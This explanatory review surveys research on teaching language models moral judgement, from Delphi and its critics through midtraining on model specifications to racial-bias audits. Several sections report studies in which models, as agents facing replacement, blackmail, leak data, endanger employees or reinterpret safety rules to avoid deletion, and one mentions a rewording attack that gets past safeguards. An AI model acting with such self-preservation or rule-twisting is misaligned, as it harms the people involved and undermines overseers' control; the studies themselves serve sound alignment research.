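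Σ *wᵢxᵢ* + Σ *xᵢⱼ*.

Here *xᵢ* is 1 if the system keeps verdict *i* and 0 if it drops it, and *wᵢ* is that verdict's weight. For each conflicting pair, *xᵢⱼ* can be 1 only if the system drops at least one of the two. Delphi's verdicts on the original act and its paraphrases have a weight of 3. Its verdicts on the parts and the verdicts from Gert's rules each have a weight of 1.

A simplified version of one of the researchers' examples shows how this works. Delphi classified "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral. Suppose it condemns two paraphrases, and the system applies the rule against killing in two slightly different ways, both of which condemn the act. Delphi's original verdict conflicts with the other four. Keeping all five verdicts gives a score of 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11. Dropping the original verdict lowers this to 8 but adds 4 points for the conflicts removed, for a total of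 12. The system therefore drops that verdict, and a majority vote of the rest condemns genocide.

The system can override Gert's rules. The rule against killing has a third of the weight of Delphi's judgement of the act, and enough contrary verdicts can outweigh it. This lets the system accept shooting a bear to save a child. But a rule such as "race does not count", added in the same way, would not guarantee that race had no influence.

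The hybrid was 3.7 per cent more accurate than Delphi on difficult questions from the public and 2.0 per cent less accurate on the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues consider this small loss worthwhile for a system whose verdicts people can trace to particular judgements and rules. The loss is hard to interpret because answers on the Norm Bank are scored against crowdworkers' verdicts, even where a rule might have rightly overruled them. A system that corrected a common prejudice would therefore score lower.

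### The case against a moral average

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, call systems like Delphi "unsafe at any accuracy". They argue that the standard training method can at best reproduce the judgements of a particular population at a particular time.

A small calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose 100 people judge the same act, and 70 call it wrong while 30 call it acceptable. If the model assigns a probability *p* to "wrong", training makes

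−70 ln *p* − 30 ln(1 − *p*)

as small as possible, which happens at *p* = 0.7. The model has then described the disagreement accurately. But if it always gives its most probable answer, it will call the act wrong every time, and the views of the other 30 people will disappear.

Talat and colleagues compare this with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close. Weighing the ox can confirm that, but no measurement can settle a moral question. In some parts of Europe, most people hold prejudiced views about Roma. A model trained on their judgements could reproduce the prejudice, and sampling more people from the same population would not correct it.

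They also object to what the Norm Bank counts as moral. Delphi judged it bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is medical advice. Its advice to Mormons not to drink coffee reflects a religious rule. Many of the situations came from Reddit, and most are only a few words long. A deputy head can ask the girl with the phone what happened, but the model has to judge these situations without knowing who did what to whom.

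Their deepest objection is that Delphi can't answer for its verdicts or take part in moral argument. Views about slavery and homosexuality changed because people argued with the majority. The crowdworkers could defend their own judgements, but they have no control over the new ones that a model derives from them. Talat and colleagues would rather have machines with specific safety features, as cars have seat belts, than machines that make moral judgements.

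In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Kathleen Fraser, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Esma Balkir gave Delphi standard questionnaires about moral beliefs to see whether it had learned a general moral outlook from its examples. Its answers were sometimes inconsistent, but they tended to reflect the moral principles of the groups that its annotators came from. This supports the generalists' claim that learners can extract a broad pattern from particular judgements. It also means that people who ask Delphi about right and wrong tend to get the views of groups that nobody chose for their moral wisdom.

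Jiang and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that Delphi mainly reflects the views of educated white Americans, and report that it labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. They think future models need judgements from a wider range of people. But they reject the idea that moral disagreement makes the project hopeless, citing research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities between societies.

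Delphi's researchers mainly defend it by saying that it describes what people think rather than prescribing what anyone should do. Talat and colleagues reply that any moral judgement is a prescription, whatever its makers intended. That seems too strong, because a pollster can report that most people condemn an act without condemning it herself. But Delphi's answers simply call an act wrong, without attributing that judgement to the people surveyed. Delphi's researchers also used it to steer another program towards more moral stories, which goes beyond describing opinion.

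Another weakness of the defence based on similarities between societies is that it only answers people who think morality varies too much to teach. Talat and colleagues would object even if everyone agreed. A school where all the teachers thought that Black students needed harsher punishment would produce very consistent files. The girl's mother would still have nobody to argue with, even though Delphi could learn to predict those teachers' verdicts almost perfectly.

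## Experiments that compare examples with stated principles

Companies that build chatbots rely on written principles much more than Delphi's researchers did. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had a model answer harmful requests, criticise its answers against principles from a short list written by people, and revise the answers. They fine-tuned the model on the revised answers. A model then compared pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted the principles better, and the researchers used these judged cases in place of human ratings of harmfulness.

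OpenAI added written reasoning in 2024 with a method called *deliberative alignment*. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A model receives a request along with detailed safety rules, and reasons in writing about how the rules apply before it answers. A second model filters out poor reasoning. The developers then train on the request, the reasoning and the answer, but leave out the rules, so the model learns from reasoned verdicts rather than from the rules themselves.

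Neither method shows whether principles add anything to a good set of examples. To find out, a researcher has to keep the examples the same and vary the principles.

### Two explanations for the same cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) started with two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta that had been pretrained but not yet trained to chat. They trained the first copy on documents explaining that the model has certain tastes in cheese because it values affordability. The second copy's documents explained the same tastes by an attachment to American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations, in which the assistant said, for example, that it preferred cream cheese to Brie.

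The two models gave different answers to questions that weren't about cheese. The first tended to prefer cheaper and more accessible art, transport and fashion. The second was more inclined to endorse pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues call the extra stage *model spec midtraining* because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning and teaches the content of a model specification.

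The cheese conversations fitted more than one lesson, like the ninety school files that fitted both a rule about earlier offences and a rule about race. Models learned different lessons from the conversations because they had first read documents that gave different explanations. The conversations were also necessary, since models that had read only the documents generalised less well. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents had to present the preferences as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning the two together was not enough.

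Both explanations worked, and neither was truer than the other. If a school told a new deputy head that it suspends repeat offenders because they have already had a second chance, he might learn a fair rule from the ninety files. If it told him that students from group A need firmer handling, he might learn a racist one from the same files. Whoever writes the explanation therefore strongly influences what the learner takes from the cases.

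The cheese conversations also agreed with whichever explanation the model had read. The racist judges' files, however, would contradict a principle that race does not count. This experiment doesn't show whether a model would follow the files or the principle.

### An agent that expects to be replaced

Li and colleagues also tested how midtraining affects more serious conduct. In these tests the model works as an *agent*, meaning it uses tools to carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. It handles a company's email, which includes messages indicating that the company may replace it. It can then prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger.

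The researchers wrote a specification about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. They trained two Alibaba models on documents discussing this specification, and then on short conversations in which an assistant behaves as the specification recommends. For comparison, they trained the same models only on conversations that included the assistant's written reasoning, as in the first stage of deliberative alignment.

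| Training | Misbehaviour, Qwen2.5-32B | Misbehaviour, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Documents alone or examples alone produced much worse results than the two together. The conversations did not involve tools, email or a threat of replacement that the models had to discover for themselves, so the models were applying what they had learned to a very different situation.

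In Qwen3-32B, the reasoned examples removed 40 of the 54 percentage points of misbehaviour, which left little for reading the documents first to improve. In Qwen2.5-32B, they removed only 20 of 68 points, and the version that had read the documents did far better.

Li and colleagues then varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000, while keeping the documents at 41 million *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. Models that had read the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach a comparable result. The reduction in total training material was smaller, because the documents are training material too. With enough reasoned examples, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions came close to zero misbehaviour, so the test could no longer distinguish them. A harder test might have shown a difference, but this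 result is no evidence that a learner with plenty of reasoned verdicts also needs to study the principles separately.

The specification also covered self-preservation, the motive that the tests were designed to provoke. The researchers did not study other kinds of misbehaviour, and The Decoder notes that they did not test whether the effect survives *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers adds that the models in the agent tests were trained to chat before they were trained on the documents. Usually the documents come first, as they did for the cheese models.

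### Rules with and without their reasons

AI companies disagree about what a specification should contain. Li and colleagues contrast OpenAI's Model Spec, which leans towards clear rules, with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more weight on values and judgement. They say developers have mostly settled such questions by philosophical argument. They instead ran an experiment using midtraining.

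The experiment used three specifications based on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second explained the values and motives behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many narrower subrules, and was as long as the second. The models received the same amount of training material for each specification.

Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour compared with the bare rules. The two differed most clearly in what Li and colleagues call *policy misuse*, where a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. In an example from The Decoder, a model treats its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule is supposed to prevent.

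| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Policy misuse is a form of special pleading, which generalists recommend principles partly to prevent. In this experiment, however, bare principles gave the models material for it. If nobody has explained the purpose of a rule against irreversible actions, it can be interpreted as forbidding the deletion of an AI system. That interpretation is much harder to defend for a reader who knows that the rule exists to protect people from an agent's mistakes. Subrules helped too, but someone had to foresee the situations they covered.

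The Decoder reports that concrete guidance also worked better than general advice, such as an instruction to behave like an ethical human. The successful specification included both definite rules and the reasons for them.

### Examples that show their reasoning

A few days later Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which examined why Claude sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests and how to train it not to. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are now well behind the company's current models. The main comparison averaged Sonnet 4's results on three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the extra training, it misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases.

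The researchers first generated tens of thousands of similar situations and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Training on these only reduced the rate of misbehaviour to 15 per cent, although every transcript showed an assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the tests.

They then generated new responses to the same kind of situation with an extra instruction. The most effective instruction told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, work openly within society's rules and leave final decisions to people. The researchers removed the instruction before training the model on the responses. The assistant again behaved well in all of them, but it was now more likely to discuss its ethical obligations instead of just passing over the chance to do harm. Training on these responses reduced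 misbehaviour to about 3 per cent.

Examples of good conduct accounted for 7 percentage points of the 19-point fall, and examples that also showed ethical reasoning accounted for the other 12. The reasoning appeared in the response a user would see, because the researchers had turned off the model's separate private reasoning. These examples are reasoned verdicts, since each contains a situation, a decision and the considerations behind it.

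With about 85 million tokens of such examples, misbehaviour fell to roughly 1 per cent. The researchers matched that result with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma, perhaps because breaking a rule would help to achieve something reasonable, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The assistant in these conversations has no tools and nothing of its own at risk, yet a model trained on them was less likely to commit blackmail when its own survival was at stake.

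Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering many kinds of misconduct, and the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did better on it than those trained on either set of temptations. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the tests before releasing it. That model hardly ever committed blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Similarly, a deputy head who had practised only on phone-cheating cases might handle the next one very well but deal badly with a stolen laptop.

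### Better reasons or better answers

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can be more effective than showing the behaviour alone, and that doing both seems to work best. Their experiments support the second conclusion more directly than the first, because the researchers used the principles to produce the 3-million-token set, but the set itself consisted entirely of examples.

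The researchers divided Claude's constitution into sections and had a model invent dilemmas for each. Claude drafted the user's question and then improved it. It wrote a first answer under an instruction to follow the constitution, then rewrote that answer with the relevant section provided. When the researchers left out the step that improved the questions, misbehaviour rose from about 1 per cent to 2 per cent, which could have been chance. When they left out the final rewrite, it rose to 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

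So the written constitution made a large difference even though it was not in the training conversations, because it helped the teacher. A school could do something similar by asking an experienced head to consult the sheet of principles while rewriting the reasons in each of the binder's files. The deputy head would then learn from the binder and might never see the sheet.

The 19 per cent figure is also evidence that the presence of reasons does not explain the results by itself. The first answers were already advice on ethical dilemmas, written under an instruction to follow the constitution, so they presumably contained reasons too. The rewrite may have improved those reasons, the advice itself, the tone or the attention to detail. The instruction that reduced misbehaviour from 15 to 3 per cent also changed several things at once, since it called for openness and deference as well as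 reflection. Kutasov and colleagues often say, fairly, that they varied the *quality* of the responses.

A cleaner experiment would delete the explanations from the best answers without changing the decisions. Another would replace the explanations with equally long and careful ones that are irrelevant to the decision. A rise in misbehaviour in both cases would be good evidence that the model was learning from the reasons.

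The tests also measured something rather different from the deputy head's problem. Hardly anyone doubts that blackmail is wrong, and a model that commits it has probably not misjudged how much each factor counts. In one transcript, the model says its plan could be considered blackmail and goes ahead because the stakes are high. A deputy head has to decide how much an offence from two years ago matters, and to keep a student's race from affecting the answer. A model could become much less willing to sabotage its employers without getting any better at either task.

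### Whether the lessons last

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Training on a large set of this material reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Models learned the constitution better from documents than from the same information written as questions and answers. In a smaller Claude model, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning on harmful requests.

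OpenAI obtained a much less encouraging result two months earlier. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Tomek Korbak and colleagues made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's older reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 documents, such as news features and film plots, about AI systems that chose to behave well, another on the same number about systems that chose to behave badly, and the third on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

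On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the first two versions performed mostly alike, and both did at least as well as the third. In one test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the version trained on text about badly behaved systems did better than the one trained on text about good ones. When the models worked as agents, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

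The two results are compatible. OpenAI's documents described fictional choices and the AI system's reasons for them, but they did not teach a specification, and no examples of good conduct followed. Li and colleagues had found that documents alone had much less effect than documents and examples together. Kutasov and colleagues continued to train their model on how to respond to harmful requests, while OpenAI trained its model on mathematics and coding. What a model learns from reading about good behaviour may fade if later training never requires it.

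In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers adapted Li and colleagues' method to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, training it first on documents about the desired traits and then on conversations that displayed those traits. They report that the conversations were effective at making the traits carry over to unfamiliar situations, which is some evidence for using examples.

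Anthropic has since become more cautious. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, who studies what happens inside the company's models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May experiments showed ways to improve on ordinary examples, but it still isn't safe to assume that a model will apply a principle wherever it is relevant.

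### Precedents instead of guidelines

The best direct evidence in favour of cases comes from decisions where people disagree about what the written rules mean. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025; first circulated in 2023) compared two ways of helping people reach a decision. One group of participants saw a list of guidelines and marked any that applied. The other saw 15 similar past cases, each with its decision but no reasons, and marked the ones that should count as precedents.

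Chen and Zhang asked 35 members of three communities on the discussion site Reddit to judge whether moderators should keep or remove comments, and 60 paid participants to rate how toxic social media posts were on a scale from 1 to 5. Chen and Zhang also gave both tasks to language models. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the decision or rating that the relevant group had originally given.

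| Group | Gain from precedents, people | Gain from precedents, language models |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts but not been a target | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |
| Reddit's Coronavirus community | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| Reddit's Games community | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| Reddit's AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 points (not significant) | 10.6 points (not significant) |

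These large gains appear in four of the five groups, for both people and machines. The exception is a community where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Chen and Zhang suggest that it may be unusually tolerant of doubtful comments. If its moderators allow most comments, there is less for precedents to clarify.

The gains depended on making the precedents binding. Participants marked the relevant cases and then gave their own verdict, but the method based the answer only on the decisions in the marked cases. When Chen and Zhang used the participants' own verdicts instead, precedents were no better than guidelines in the four groups that had benefited. The pattern was reversed in AmItheAsshole, where participants who saw precedents but could depart from them beat the guidelines by 20 points.

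Apparently people were better at recognising which old cases resembled the new one than at predicting what their community would decide. This fits the particularist idea that a good judge can see a relevant similarity without stating a principle. But the participants still had to decide what was relevant each time they marked one case as a precedent and rejected another, using judgement they already had before the experiment.

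The measure of accuracy also favours precedents. Chen and Zhang drew the old and new cases from the same record, so the precedents were samples of what participants had to predict, while the guidelines were an attempt to summarise it. As with Delphi, copying a prejudice in the record would have raised the score. The study shows that cases convey a group's standards better than its guidelines do, which is useful if those standards are good.

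Feng and colleagues designed their repository of legal questions, which Chen and Zhang helped to build, to improve on an existing record by collecting new judgements. Members of the public would see five kinds of response to each question, ranging from a refusal to a specific answer with facts. They would rate how appropriate each response was, how likely it was to harm them, and how likely to harm someone else who asked the same question. They could also edit unclear cases. Feng and colleagues offered the repository as a complement to written constitutions and did not test whether it made a model behave better. Caputo, who has since begun working with the team, describes the next step as using the repository to guide a model's answers to new questions.

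### Detailed rules or a short rule with cases

Jin and colleagues ran a test of that general kind on requests that might be dangerous. Their first example is a teacher who wants students to attack a simple website he set up for a cybersecurity class. A model that follows the rule "refuse all cyberattack generation" will not help him, but one that has learned from cases might detect that the target is harmless and that the code would be of little use elsewhere.

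The researchers first gave models either a long list of safety rules or a short general rule with illustrative cases. The long list made every model less helpful with harmless requests. They suggest that it made models too sensitive to threatening words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company. The short rule with cases prevented harmful answers better than the long list in all three models they tried. But when another model kept rewording a harmful request to get around the safeguards, both kinds of guidance made the two Llama models more likely to comply with it than no guidance did.

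Jin and colleagues then trained two small models on 500 requests. Some versions learned from reasoning based on the detailed rules, and others from reasoning based on the short rule and cases. A third set learned to refuse every request with the same sentence, in effect a verdict without reasoning. The scores in the table measure how much useful help the models gave with harmful requests under the rewording attack, so lower is better.

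| Training | Llama-3-8B | Deepthought-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 69.3 |
| Refusals without reasons | 32.0 | 43.1 |
| Reasoning from detailed rules | 33.9 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning from a short rule and cases | 27.5 | 66.0 |

Training on refusals without reasons gave Deepthought by far the best protection, but models trained this way also refused many harmless requests. All 500 training requests fell into hazardous categories, so these refusals could not teach a model when to help. Adding reasons made the same requests more informative, because a model that learns why one request is dangerous has some basis for recognising that another is harmless.

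Reasoning from cases beat reasoning from detailed rules for both models, though only by 1.5 points for Deepthought. The versions with cases also had much shorter rules, so the cases may have helped or the long rules may have hurt performance. Testing a short rule without cases, and long rules with cases, would have separated the two effects. Even the winning version started from a principle, an instruction to reflect on social norms and the law.

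### When the precedents are wrong

Chen and Zhang treated past decisions as correct, but real records contain mistakes. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested how a model decides when it has both a written policy and precedents that may conflict with it. They paraphrased nine public policies on matters such as refunds and warranties, and wrote 65 borderline requests. In one, a guest wants a refund from Airbnb because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers an advertised amenity that does not work but excludes minor inconveniences.

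Each request came with three similar past cases. The researchers changed the recorded decisions in these cases but not the facts. They also swapped cases that deserved approval under the policy for cases that deserved denial. The table shows how often the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the new request. With no precedents, it approved 51.5 per cent of requests.

| Recorded decision on the three past cases | Past cases deserved approval | Past cases deserved denial |
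|---|---|---|
| All approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| No decision shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| All denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded past decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the model's approvals by 39.1 percentage points on average, although the policy and the facts of every case stayed the same and the model was instructed to apply the written criteria. When the researchers added a warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the criteria decide, the effect fell from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling the model outright not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect only to 29.1 points, so a factor it had been told to ignore still influenced its verdicts.

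More capable models were better at resisting the recorded decisions. Three of the six Claude and GPT models that Yao and colleagues tested also followed those decisions, but the largest model in each family did not. One of the largest, GPT-6.1 Sol, moved slightly away from the recorded decisions in one version of the test. A powerful model may therefore be able to keep to a written principle when the precedents beside it are wrong. But Yao and colleagues showed the models only three precedents at a time and did not train them on any. A model that has learned from ten thousand prejudiced verdicts has the prejudice in its weights, and relabelling three precedents does not remove it.

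In all six Claude and GPT models, the facts of the old cases had an effect even when no decisions were shown. Past cases that deserved approval made the model *less* likely to approve the new request, by between 13 and 41 points. Ten minutes of hot water looked like a minor inconvenience next to a guest who had no water at all. Similarly, a deputy head may be more lenient with the girl with the phone after reading three files about students who sold exam papers than after reading three about students who glanced at a neighbour's screen.

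### Why OpenAI rewrote its principles

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America reports in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) that the revision also removed much of the detailed guidance on style.

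This is close to the reasoning that Li and colleagues tested when they compared bare rules with explained ones. OpenAI still uses rules, however. In March, its *Our approach to the Model Spec* described the Spec as covering both background values and explicit rules, and the new version keeps firm safety boundaries and an order of priority among instructions. It also warns against too much independent judgement, because a model that privately decides what people really want may override their choices, although one that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases that nobody foresaw.

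According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it was exploring training methods to help them learn the Spec's principles.

The Spec also contains worked examples, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many of the new ones are badly chosen. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he objects that their answers are overdetermined, meaning several considerations all support the same answer, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The five values often conflict, as he says, and an example in which honesty, care and minimising harm all support the same answer doesn't show which should take priority when they conflict.

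## Tests for racial bias in the judgements of language models

Researchers test a language model for racial bias by changing the race of a person in a case and comparing the verdicts. A school that lets a language model draft its penalties can give the model the sheet of principles, including the line that race does not count, but the school still won't know whether the model follows that line. Delphi's answers mostly affirmed that people of every race have the same rights, but they revealed little about how it judged particular cases.

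### Changing only the name

The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made this method famous in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés, some under white-sounding names and some under Black-sounding ones. Employers called back about 9.7 per cent of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.5 per cent of those with Black-sounding names. A *matched-pair audit* of a language model applies the same idea, and the model can judge both versions of every case.

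Suppose the school has files on 100 old cheating cases. It submits each file to the model twice, once with a name that suggests a Black student and once with a name that suggests a white one.

| | White version suspended | White version warned |
|---|---|---|
| Black version suspended | 30 | 8 |
| Black version warned | 2 | 60 |

The model suspends 38 of the Black versions and 32 of the white ones, a gap of 6 percentage points. In 90 pairs the name made no difference, so all the evidence comes from the ten split pairs. If the model leaned neither way, those ten would fall like coin tosses, and ten tosses give a split of 8 to 2 or worse about 11 per cent of the time. Auditors usually apply *McNemar's test*, which computes

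χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

from the numbers of split pairs in each direction, *b* and *c*. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time. The school's audit gives 5²/10 = 2.5, which proves little. With 1,000 files and the same proportions, the split would be 80 to 20 and the value 34.8, and the school could be confident that the model treats the two names differently.

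A gap of zero would not prove that the model ignores race. If five of the ten split pairs had gone each way, the two groups would have had equal suspension rates, but changing the name would still have changed the penalty in ten files. The audit also does not test whether the rest of each file is biased. If the girl with the phone has an earlier offence on record because teachers watched her more closely, that offence appears in both versions of her file.

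### Race stated and race implied

An early audit found bias in a direction many people would not have expected. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Anthropic's Claude 2.0 to make 70 kinds of hypothetical decision, such as whether to grant someone parole, a loan or a scholarship. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. They varied the person's age, sex and race, sometimes stating race and sex outright and sometimes implying them with a name.

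Tamkin and colleagues scored each group by how much belonging to it changed the log-odds of a "yes", ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), compared with being a white man of 60. A score of 1 would raise a 50 per cent chance of a "yes" to 73 per cent. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and it disfavoured older people. The racial effects were much smaller when only a name indicated race, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. They suggested that training meant to counteract racism might have overcorrected.

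They then added instructions. The most effective ones told the model that the law forbade it to consider protected characteristics, or asked it to imagine a profile with those characteristics removed. These cut the average score to about 0.15, equivalent to raising a 50 per cent chance to 54 per cent. The model's decisions otherwise stayed close to the originals, with a correlation of about 0.92. So stating a principle worked fairly well on descriptions a paragraph long.

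A few months later, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested for racial bias using dialect alone, without a racial label or a name. Models read short texts in African American English or standard American English and answered questions about the writer. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". The models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where such a text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of the others. When the crime was first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 22.8 per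 cent of the others.

Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose developers had trained it on people's ratings of its answers. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3 favoured words like "aggressive" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5 favoured "brilliant" and "passionate". For people who merely wrote in African American English, both models favoured words like "lazy" and "dirty". Training on the ratings had reduced open prejudice but had no detectable effect on covert prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues describe this as teaching models to hide their racism, but their explanation is simply that developers and raters recognise open racism and correct it, while nobody at the time was correcting models for their response to a dialect.

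### When realistic details bring bias back

Instructions against discrimination were also fragile. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to decide which job applicants to interview. They used real résumés and changed the names to suggest a different race or sex. Every request included one of four instructions against bias, from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles.

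When the request contained little beyond the résumé, the instructions worked, and the four freely downloadable models that Karvonen and Marks tested showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might, and the same instructions failed. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

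Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase praising diversity from Meta's description of itself, which suggests that those phrases were not the main cause.

Asking the commercial models to reason before they answered removed the racial gap, but also telling them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought it back. Nobody could have predicted these effects from the principle, which was the same throughout. A school that tested its model on short summaries would therefore learn little about what the model does with a full file, a parent's letter and the school's mission statement.

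Removing names did not solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks made the résumés anonymous and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. An applicant's college can indicate more than race, but the next experiment provided some evidence that race caused the preference.

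### Editing race out of the model

Each layer of a language model represents every piece of text it is given as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Karvonen and Marks gave the models short texts in which names signalled race, then averaged the points for the Black-associated texts and, separately, for the white-associated ones. The direction from one average to the other tracks race.

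They then changed each point **v** as the model worked:

**v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**.

Here **u** is a vector of length 1 in the race direction, **v**·**u** measures how far the point lies along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If Black-associated texts average 5 along this direction and white-associated texts average 1, the midpoint is 3. Points at 4.6 and 0.8 both move to 3, and their positions in every perpendicular direction stay the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and sex at every layer.

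In the four downloadable models, the edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. It also shrank the gap between applicants from different colleges, although the texts used to find the direction had nothing to do with colleges. This suggests that the models had been inferring race from the college, and that editing can reduce the effect of a proxy for race that people overlooked when deleting information from the file.

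The edit lowered Mistral's score on a broad test of knowledge by 0.1 points and the smaller Gemma-3 model's by 3.7. It requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a school that uses a commercial chatbot over the internet can't make the edit. Neutralising race does no harm when an employer chooses whom to interview, but a model edited this way might be less able to recognise why "go back where you came from" was a racist insult.

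### Audits of newer models

Audits published in 2026 mostly find small gaps, and these often favour Black people. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested each of 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, on 24,024 pairs of applications. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, called back only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points.

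Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. However, only one of their models dates from 2023, and Claude 2.0, from the same year, already favoured Black people in Tamkin and colleagues' audit. Every model Gao and colleagues tested also gave different answers to the two names in at least 547 pairs, whereas a judge who ignored names would have done so in none.

Other kinds of test have found bias in the opposite direction. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 audit of systems that search for résumés by their similarity to a job description. The systems favoured white-associated names in 85 per cent of comparisons. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites another audit, which tested requests for advice and found that names associated with Black women received the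 worst outcomes.

The way an auditor asks the question may explain some of this disagreement. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients. The models rated each case, answered yes or no, or ranked four cases. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white people and other groups was statistically significant after Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for the number of tests.

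To check that their method could detect a bias, the researchers deliberately shifted one group by half a place in the rankings, and the analysis estimated the shift at 0.48 places. It was less reliable for shifts of a tenth of a place or less. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as the racial penalty an earlier study had reported, but in lending and emergency care they could not.

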